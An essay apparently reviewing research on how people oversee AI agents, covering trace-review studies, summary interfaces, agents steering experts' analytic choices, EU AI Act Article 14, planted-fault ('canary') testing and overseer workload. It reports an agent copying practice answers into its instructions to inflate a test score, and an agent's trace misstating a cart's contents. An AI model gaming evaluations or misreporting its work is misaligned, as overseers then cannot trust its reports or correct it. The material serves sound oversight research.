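When software approves most of an agent's actions, a person may not look at the work until the agent has finished. People usually check it by reading the trace, the record of the agent's plans, actions and stated reasons.

### Errors that people miss

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies by a team mostly from Microsoft Research. In each study, 12 employees of a large technology company checked the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser and lists its steps beside screenshots of the pages it visits.

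In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. The agent had to put a Hawaiian pizza in an online shopping cart, list every tuna appetiser on a recipe site, and work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Participants could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser or try again. The result was still wrong in 1 of 9 completed attempts at the pizza task, 5 of 10 at the recipe task and 10 of 12 at the aquarium task.

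In the aquarium task, the agent's most common error was estimating the youth price when it could not find one. It did this in six attempts. Three participants noticed, but none reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price, and only two participants noticed. The researchers counted this assumption as an error only if the participant had specified otherwise.

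The only failed pizza order is the clearest example of a misleading trace. The participant had added garlic puffs and fries, and the agent's log showed three items in the cart. The participant read the log and believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two items.

### Three shorter summaries

Participants found the full trace long and repetitive, so the researchers designed three summaries. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A "citation" summary explained the answer in a short text with links to screenshots. A "specification" listed the agent's assumptions and the requirements for the answer, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had met.

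In the second study, participants used each summary to judge three finished tasks, two of which had wrong answers. They could also open the full trace.

| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 390 seconds |
| Citation | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 525 seconds |

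People did best with the specification, but they also spent longest on it and went back to the full trace most often. Each summary had its own tasks, so the flowchart's tasks may have been harder.

### Why a sensible process misleads

People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had approached the task sensibly. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable". But a sensible plan can fail at a single step. In most of the failed recipe attempts, the agent went to the right site but did not scroll down to the appetisers, and a summary of the plan would look the same whether or not it had scrolled.

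A sensible-looking process is good evidence that an answer is right only if wrong answers rarely come with one. Suppose that 70 per cent of an agent's answers are right, and that the process looks sensible for 95 per cent of the right answers and 90 per cent of the wrong ones. Seeing a sensible process then raises the chance that the answer is right from 70 per cent to only 71 per cent. A more specific check, such as finding the quoted price on the aquarium's own page, might succeed for 95 per cent of right answers and 20 per cent of wrong ones. Passing that check would raise the chance from 70 per cent to 92 per cent.

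A process that looks wrong is more informative, and with the same invented numbers it would lower the chance to 54 per cent. Participants found some errors this way. One realised that the agent had never read a review to check whether the reviewer had a child, although the task required it.

Missing steps are harder to notice because the trace lists only what the agent did. One participant said they could check particular facts but had to trust that the agent's search was complete.

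### Faster checking, more confidence

For the third study, the researchers built an interface around the specification and linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant part of the trace. Twelve new participants judged four finished tasks with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong.

Participants judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new interface and 35 of 48 with the ordinary trace, a difference that chance could easily explain. The averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each, so the whole gain came from accepting two more right answers. When people caught an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the ordinary trace, though in such a small study this could also be chance.

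More worryingly, people using the new interface were about as confident when they accepted a wrong answer as when they accepted a right one. Their average confidence on a seven-point scale was 4.82 for wrong answers and 4.71 for right ones, compared with 3.64 and 5.05 for people using the ordinary trace. With the new interface, people's doubts were therefore no longer a useful sign that an answer was wrong.

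The researchers wrote the interface's notes by hand, following the agent's own reasoning, so people got a better-organised version of the agent's account with the same mistakes in it. For example, if the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the interface showed a green tick beside it. Participants could also use the browser freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the interfaces. Several said they would not make that effort in everyday life.

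A clearer display helps people find information in a trace. In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) tested a display that separates an agent's reasoning, commands, files and use of time. Eight people answered questions about two traces, one in AgentGUI and one in a standard dashboard with the same kinds of information. They took 90 seconds per question and answered 93 per cent correctly with AgentGUI, compared with 145 seconds and 80 per cent with the dashboard. Part of the gap in accuracy comes from one participant who scored 50 per cent with the dashboard.

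These were look-up questions, and the researchers told participants where to find the relevant information. An overseer normally has to work out what to ask and where to look. The study also had no live supervision, so it can't show whether people would step in sooner.

One trace shows why looking things up can still matter. An agent was asked to write instructions to help an AI model answer medical questions. The agent copied the answers to the practice questions into the instructions, which the task forbade. The model then scored 100 per cent on the practice questions and 42 per cent on the real test. Someone who saw only the practice score would have been impressed, but they could have learned that it was inflated by finding the copied answers in the trace.

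### How developers check in practice

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers who regularly use coding agents at work. The developers set limits before an agent starts, plan the work with it, watch it as it runs, and review the result. They found agents' code difficult to review, and some took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

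A test runs the code, so it is better evidence than the agent's statement that the code works. But tests cover only the cases that somebody thought of, and Dhanorkar and colleagues cite research on agents' code that passed its tests and was still broken. If the agent also wrote the tests, one misunderstanding of the task could cause errors in both the code and the tests.

The researchers conclude that developers aim for "efficient, not perfect, oversight". Twelve of the 17 developers interviewed worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company, and most were very experienced. The interviews show that skilled people take shortcuts in oversight, but they don't measure how many errors get through as a result.

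Developers can also give agents work that is easy to check. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. They tended to give the company's AI model, Claude, tasks whose results they could "sniff-check" fairly easily. More than half said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work. The survey took place in August 2025, when models were much weaker than they are now, and many said the boundary between what they would and wouldn't delegate kept moving.

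### More output than anyone can read

Anthropic's staff had far more to check in August 2026 than a year earlier. The agents that employees ran interactively worked six hours for every hour an employee worked (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026, *How employment is changing at Anthropic*). Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

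Employees responded by building tools that show what agents are doing and by monitoring their work. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the report, says that the share of work spent managing agents rose from 10 to 22 per cent, and that agents in interactive sessions spent about 80 per cent of the time waiting for a person's input.

In a 40-hour week, 22 per cent is about nine hours, while reading all the output would take about twenty. If both figures applied to the same employee, they could read less than half of the output, even if they spent all nine hours reading. The figures are rough because Anthropic estimated the time spent managing agents from summaries of chats. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) also relays outside researchers' doubts about the motives and framing of the report, which came shortly before an expected stock-market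 listing. The ratio may be very different at other companies. But wherever agents produce more than people can read, people have to rely on samples and summaries.

### Judgement calls and the agent's opinion

Even a reviewer who read everything and found every error would miss some of an agent's influence. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a common assumption that the agent does the work while the expert still makes the important decisions. In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested that assumption in a randomised trial with 50 professionals who estimate cause and effect from data.

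Each participant spent about an hour using Claude Code to analyse invented data from a fictional farming cooperative. They had to estimate what an advisory programme had achieved and recommend expanding or ending it. This involved four analytical decisions, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists:

- whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost
- whether to compare farms after adjusting for their differences, or to compare how they changed over time
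- whether to assess all the cooperative's farms or only those enrolled in the programme
- whether to count every farm equally or give more weight to farms that produce more.

A competent analyst could defend either option in each case. For each decision and for the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which option the participant's agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, never falsify data, and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

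Participants chose the agent's option in 86 per cent of the analytical decisions. If they had ignored the agent, they would have matched it about half the time by chance. They were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative. On the simplest reading, the agent's option, which was set by a coin toss, determined 72 per cent of the decisions. People would have made the other 28 per cent the same way regardless, and half of those matched the agent's option by chance.

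KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that in 77 per cent of decisions, the agent gave its view before the participant had taken a position. In 39 per cent, the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Even when participants had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, 60 per cent switched.

Participants' explanations mostly concealed the agent's influence. Asked to justify their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, and only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer. About half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's, and nobody suspected that the agent's position had been assigned. A manager reading these justifications would usually have seen an expert's reasons, with no sign that they came from the agent.

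People sometimes have innocent reasons for leaving out what influenced them. Someone persuaded by a good argument can fairly adopt it, and someone asked to justify a statistical method may not think to mention who suggested it. But people also misjudge what has influenced them. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers manipulated the prices on property listings. The prices swayed experienced estate agents as much as students, but the estate agents largely denied it.

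### How much the trial proves

Both options in this trial were reasonable, so following the agent was not a mistake. An analyst with no strong preference between two sound methods loses little by accepting the agent's suggestion.

The agent's effect on the final recommendation is uncertain. Participants were 17 percentage points more likely to make a recommendation if the agent favoured it, but chance could explain this (p = 0.069). In an exploratory analysis, Herdagdelen and colleagues correctly predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations from the agent's assigned positions on the earlier decisions, compared with 61 per cent from always guessing the more common recommendation. The agent may therefore have influenced the final recommendation through the earlier decisions, but this evidence is weaker than the 86 per cent figure.

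The participants knew the statistical methods but not farming, and nearly a third had at most two years of analysis experience. Experts working in their own field might resist more. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 people had started, although random assignment makes an effect as large as 72 points hard to dismiss.

The researchers had also told the agent to take sides. Without such instructions, the agent was still far from neutral and chose the same five options in 91 per cent of runs. If ten analysts use the same agent and reach the same conclusion, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among ten people who worked separately.

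### When AI helps with the checking

When an agent produces too much output for people to check, another AI system can help review it. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on tasks related to AI safety. People with AI assistance corrected the AI's errors less often, even when their overall accuracy rose.

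*AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that people caught 36.7 per cent of the AI's errors on their own and 20.6 per cent with help. Their overall accuracy was 62.5 per cent alone and 61.7 or 64.5 per cent with help, depending on the assistant. As with Skitka's students in the flight simulator, the aid helped when it was right and did harm when it was wrong, so the drop in errors caught did not show in overall accuracy.

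People are better at checking an AI's work in some settings. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for reviewing default judgments, which courts can grant when a defendant does not respond to a lawsuit. The assistant gave a recommendation on each legal requirement. Reviewers caught most of its mistakes, and on most requirements they did better with it than it did alone. The narrow questions may have helped, since one requirement is easier to check than a long chain of actions.

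### What would count as independent information

The model that does an agent's work also writes the description of it in the trace. If the model misreads a web page, it will probably act on the misreading and then record it as fact, even with no intention to deceive. By contrast, air pressure moves the needle of an old airspeed dial. The instrument can fail, as the speed sensors did on Air France 447, but its reading does not depend on how the autopilot interprets flight data.

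Besides the agent's description of its work, a trace contains screenshots, commands and the output of other programs, which can contradict that description. These are the most useful parts under Hutchins's rule that people detect errors by comparing different sources. A summary that mixes them with the agent's own statements makes the comparison harder.

| Information | Where it comes from | How it can still mislead |
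|---|---|---|
| The agent's description of its work | The model that did the work | It repeats the model's misunderstandings |
| A tidier summary of that description | The same model's account | It repeats them and may make people more confident |
| Screenshots and program output | The browser or another program | The agent chose which pages to open and which programs to run |
| Tests written before the work began | A person or a separate team | They cover only the cases somebody foresaw |
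| The cart, file or database itself | The system that the agent changed | The overseer has to know what to look for |

Anyone who looked at the cart on the pizza shop's website would have seen that an item was missing. Other checks need more knowledge. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes a person working with a team of AI agents on three experiments. The person caught 12 per cent of the agents' errors in the first two and 26 per cent in the third, often by inspecting the results. Once, the person noticed that the measurements increasingly favoured one kind of structure in the sample over another, and the agents then found a bias in how they chose what to measure.

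An agent had drawn the plots that the person looked at, so the information was only partly independent. But the plots came from measurements of the sample, and the person knew roughly what those measurements should look like. An agent also made the same kind of check on the person. When the person said that the team had not yet collected any data, the agent looked at the files on the disk and corrected the mistake.

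Software can make some of these comparisons by itself. Zhao and colleagues used a second model to audit agents that were supposed to produce 15 files from a patient's records. The second model checked the agents' folders as well as their traces, and reported what was missing to the agents. After one audit, one small model's completion rate rose from 44 to 78 per cent. This rate depended only on whether the files existed, so their contents could still have been wrong.

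People cannot check a judgement call, such as whether a large farm should count for more than a small one, against a file or web page, because the data do not determine the answer. KIberblick advises people to write down their own inclination before asking the agent. That would leave a record of any disagreement, though people might still abandon their own judgement, as the 60 per cent who switched sides suggest. An analyst can also run the analysis with each weighting. If the recommendation stays the same, it matters little who chose the weighting. If it changes, the analyst knows they need their own reason for choosing one.

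## How can an organisation tell whether its oversight works?

An organisation with many overseers has to find out how many of a system's mistakes they catch and how often they interfere when nothing is wrong. European law will soon require many organisations to have overseers, but it does not specify how many mistakes they must catch.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, which include some that mark exams or screen job applicants. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, these systems must have a design that allows people to oversee them effectively. The provider, which develops the system, builds in some of the safeguards and identifies others for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Together, these measures must enable overseers to:

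- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override what it produces
- stop it safely.

The rule is stricter for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this second check in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

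As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) sets a start date of 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as exam marking, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

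The AI Act's clause on automation bias requires only that overseers can remain aware of it. In Skitka's flight simulator, students who had learned about the bias followed fewer wrong instructions than those who had not, but missed just as many events that the software failed to announce. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that the Act focuses on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but the deployer decides how many cases each person must check in an hour.

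In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. Requiring human oversight can then make matters worse by legitimising a faulty system, because an agency can defend the system by pointing to the person who checks it, and blame that person when it fails. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both to public review.

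Green's objection is strongest where nobody has measured what the overseers catch. Article 14 of the EU AI Act says that people must be able to oversee a system "effectively", and regulators could read that word as requiring evidence. If they accept a job description and a stop button as sufficient, Green's objection will apply to the Act too.

### Figures that say little about detection

An organisation can easily document that a person was present, but this does not show that oversight works. The Uber car in Tempe had a safety driver, so it would have satisfied a rule that required only that. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) describes a person who routinely approves every output as a gate in the process who provides no oversight.

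A high approval rate, like that of Claude Code's users, can result from careless oversight or from a good system. Changes over time are a little more informative. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that take no longer when the agent's work becomes more complex. Either could mean that reviewers are paying less attention, though reviewers also get faster as they learn the job.

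Training AI systems on overseers' approvals can weaken oversight. If a tired overseer approves whatever reads smoothly, and the developer counts each approval as a success, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim. The approval rate would then rise as the oversight got worse.

User satisfaction can be just as misleading. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs that made people think before accepting an AI's advice, for instance by having them decide first or wait for the answer. In an experiment with 199 people, these designs reduced overreliance compared with only showing the AI's explanations. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so an organisation that chose its interface by user survey might well have picked one that was worse at preventing overreliance.

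To measure detection, an organisation has to know about the faults that its overseers missed. It could have experts re-examine a random sample of approved cases, which has the advantage of finding real faults. But if 1 approved case in 1,000 contains a fault, experts would have to re-examine an average of 1,000 cases to find one.

### Planting faults

Airports have a faster method, called threat image projection, in which X-ray machines can insert a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. Screeners press a button when they see a threat. The machine then reveals that the image was false, or displays a message if they missed it. The airport knows which bags had a false threat, so it can calculate screeners' hit rate during ordinary work. Screeners also get practice and feedback on objects they might otherwise never see in their careers.

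In *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) examined when such data give a fair picture of one screener. They recommended combining many results for each screener and using a large image library that represents the real range of threats. Some images are much harder than others because of the object's angle or the clutter around it, so a screener who happens to get several hard ones will look worse than a colleague who is no better.

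A projected image tests only whether the screener can read an X-ray. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through American airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 tests. Those tests covered the whole checkpoint, including the search of the traveller's body, which does not depend on reading X-rays.

Organisations can test overseers of AI agents in a similar way. Mitchell and colleagues call planted errors "canaries" and suggest that an overseer who misses one could be given a break, a different task or retraining. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands planted errors by changing only the text on the screen, but this would not be safe everywhere. If the methanol plant displayed a false low-pressure reading, the operator might respond by moving a real valve, so the plant would need to run the test in a simulator.

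Tests with planted faults also tend to overestimate how well overseers perform. People detect a larger share of faults when faults are common, and planting makes them more common than they are in normal work. The tests can include only faults that somebody has thought of, and overseers may learn to recognise the planted ones. Mitchell and colleagues add that measuring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance. Managers could use the results to judge overseers' performance, which would encourage overseers to concentrate on passing the test.

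### How many planted faults are enough?

Suppose an organisation wants to show that its overseers catch at least 95 per cent of faults. If they catch each planted fault independently with probability p, the chance that they catch all n is pⁿ. For p = 0.95 and n = 59, this is about 4.8 per cent. Overseers who catch 95 per cent of faults or fewer would therefore have less than a 5 per cent chance of a perfect score, so catching all 59 supports the claim with 95 per cent confidence. With 58 faults, the chance would be 5.1 per cent, which is slightly too high.

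| Catch rate to be shown with 95% confidence | Planted faults needed if overseers miss none | Planted faults needed if they miss one |
|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | 29 | 46 |
| At least 95% | 59 | 93 |
| At least 99% | 299 | 473 |

The organisation has to choose its column before the test begins, because if it plans for 59, sees one miss and then carries on to 93, it gives itself two chances to pass.

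A good team can easily fail this test, because overseers who catch 99 per cent of faults on average have only a 55 per cent chance of catching all 59. A failed test therefore does not show whether the overseers catch more than 95 per cent of faults.

Testing one overseer with one planted fault a week would take more than a year. Ten overseers could finish in about six weeks, but the result would measure the team's performance, not each person's. Each person would see about six faults, and someone who catches only 70 per cent of faults would have a 12 per cent chance of catching all six.

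The calculation also leaves out false alarms. An overseer who rejected every case would catch all 59 faults but would be useless, so the organisation must also count how many sound cases its overseers reject.

### Judging the person and the software together

Many organisations have software check a system's output as well as a person. Suppose the software misses 10 per cent of faults, the person misses 50 per cent, and either can stop a fault. It is tempting to multiply the two figures and conclude that only 5 per cent get past both. This is correct only if the misses are independent, meaning that the person is no more likely to miss a fault that the software missed than any other fault. The general rule is

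share missed by both = share the software misses × share of those that the person also misses

In every row of the following table, the software misses 100 of 1,000 faults and the person misses 500. Only the overlap differs.

| Share of the software's misses that the person also misses | Faults that only the person catches | Faults that both miss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 |
| 50% (independent) | 50 | 50 |
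| 80% | 20 | 80 |
| All | 0 | 100 |

The person's overall hit rate is 50 per cent in every row of the table, yet they may catch everything the software misses or none of it. When the person and the software rely on the same information, the result moves towards the bottom of the table, as seems to have happened with Claude Code's classifier and its human testers.

Two checkers can make the same mistakes even if they never speak to each other, which matters for the Act's rule on facial matches. Suppose that 80 per cent of false matches are easy to spot, and each checker wrongly confirms 5 per cent of those. The other 20 per cent show people who look very alike, and each checker wrongly confirms 80 per cent of those. Each checker then confirms 20 per cent of false matches overall. If their errors were independent, 4 per cent of false matches would get past both checkers, but in this example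 13 per cent do, because the same lookalikes fool both. A second checker with different information, such as where the person was at the time, would help more than one who only sees the same photographs.

To measure the overlap, an organisation should test people on faults that the software misses. It should choose these faults deliberately, because a random set of 59 planted faults would contain only about six of them, too few to support much of a conclusion. People should also have the software running during the test, because somebody who catches half of all faults when working alone may catch fewer after weeks of relying on software that is usually right.

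### Are people and AI better together than apart?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Adding the AI helped when people were better than the AI, but adding a person usually made the result worse when the AI was better. Combinations did worst in decision tasks and looked more promising in tasks that involved creating something.

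These experiments appeared between 2020 and mid-2023, so their averages are out of date. AI systems have improved greatly since then, and the AI is probably now the stronger partner more often. Based on the pattern in those experiments, a person who can freely overrule a stronger AI will often lower its accuracy.

Oversight could still be worthwhile in that case, because every mistake counts equally towards accuracy, however much harm it does. A person who wrongly overrules a few harmless decisions may be worth having if they also prevent a disaster. More recently, Gaube and colleagues drew on research from several fields to distinguish three increasingly demanding ways oversight can reduce harm. A person can take over when the system fails, detect its errors, or work with it so well that the pair outperforms either alone.

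An organisation can decide what it expects from its overseers and test for that. Their ability to take over needs to be tested in a simulator, and their ability to detect errors with planted faults. Only the claim that a person and software work better together than either does alone requires comparing the person, the software and both combined on the same cases.

### Oversight as a job

A test can show that overseers miss faults without explaining why, and part of the reason may be the job itself. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran workshops with 12 computer scientists and psychologists who had experience of grading. Participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 answers, which allowed less than 15 seconds per answer.

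Most participants began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's, but soon found this frustrating and impossible to finish. One said they had gone back to old habits because the layout looked like an ordinary pile of exams. Later, participants considered checking only some answers, such as those with full marks or none, those where they expected the AI to be weakest, or those from students about to fail. Some chose the answers that were easiest or most fun to check, which is understandable but unlikely to catch the worst mistakes.

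Feelings also affected which errors people wanted to correct. One participant looked for answers that had been given too many points and felt guilty about taking them away. Another preferred to look for students whom the AI had marked too harshly, and enjoyed the task more. An organisation that counted only corrections would not notice if its overseers were not correcting one kind of error.

When the groups designed their own interfaces, two left out the button for accepting each answer, so that users would not feel they had to grade every answer. Participants also wanted to know where the AI was least certain, what their responsibilities were, and what colleagues had found.

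Faas and colleagues then studied oversight in a real job. For three months, eight tutors on a university statistics course reviewed conversations between 159 students and an AI learning assistant. Each tutor had to comment on at least five conversations a week, in addition to teaching and marking. The tutors had plenty of freedom and found the workload manageable, but they described the task as boring and repetitive. Above all, they did not know whether their comments changed anything.

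The researchers used the tutors' comments only once, in the ninth week, because the lecturer wanted to check their quality first. They used them to make the assistant's explanations shorter and its hints less revealing. At the same time, they added five features to the tutors' screen. Tutors particularly liked a filter for choosing which conversations to review and a page for sharing interesting ones with each other. But they still doubted that their work mattered, and a better screen could not fix that while their comments were rarely used to change the assistant.

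Tutors used the filter to find the more stimulating conversations, so their sample cannot be used to estimate how often the assistant goes wrong. A course could let tutors choose most of their conversations and assign the rest at random.

The tutors also disagreed about what counted as a mistake. One tutor noticed having criticised something in one chat and its opposite in another. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues argue that no interface can settle such disagreements, because somebody has to decide how the assistant should behave. Until that is decided, nobody can plant a fault or calculate a hit rate.

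Several tutors enjoyed learning from the assistant's answers, but an overseer who learns the subject from a system may come to share its mistakes and so judge it less independently.

The study reports the tutors' experience of the work but gives no figures for how many of the assistant's errors they caught. It had no comparison group, and the tutors used the new features for only about three weeks. It is good evidence that an oversight job can become dull and seem pointless within a term, but much weaker evidence about which changes would make people better at it.

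### Rotation, friction and practice

In a position paper, Mitchell and colleagues propose measures to keep overseers alert and skilled. They do not test the measures, but earlier experiments are relevant to several of them.

| Proposal | What the organisation would do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Move people between tasks, or between working with and without AI | Handing a task back from time to time improved monitoring in Parasuraman's flight simulator |
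| Deliberate friction | Have people record their own view before they see the AI's, or choose whether to see it | Similar designs reduced overreliance in the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, but people disliked them |
| Unaided practice | Have people regularly do the underlying task without AI | Airline pilots' rusty skills suggest a need for it, but do not show that practice helps people catch an AI's errors |
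| Planted errors | Give a break or retraining to people who miss one | Planted errors reveal misses, but it is unclear whether the response reduces later ones |
| Tracking requests for evidence | Check whether people ask for more information when the stakes rise | None yet, as this is a new idea |

Rotation and friction are the best-supported proposals, although the evidence comes from short experiments. No participant spent months approving an AI agent's actions, and people may learn to click through a deliberate delay as quickly as they click through a permission prompt. Rotation and planted errors have the advantage of not relying on overseers to notice their own fatigue.

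An organisation that already plants faults could test these measures on its own staff. It could randomly assign half of its overseers to rotate between tasks and compare how many planted faults each half catches. If rotation raised the catch rate from 50 to 75 per cent, about 58 planted faults in each group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement. Detecting a rise from 50 to 60 per cent with the same probability would require nearly 390 in each group, and more if each overseer saw several faults, because one person's results tend to be similar.
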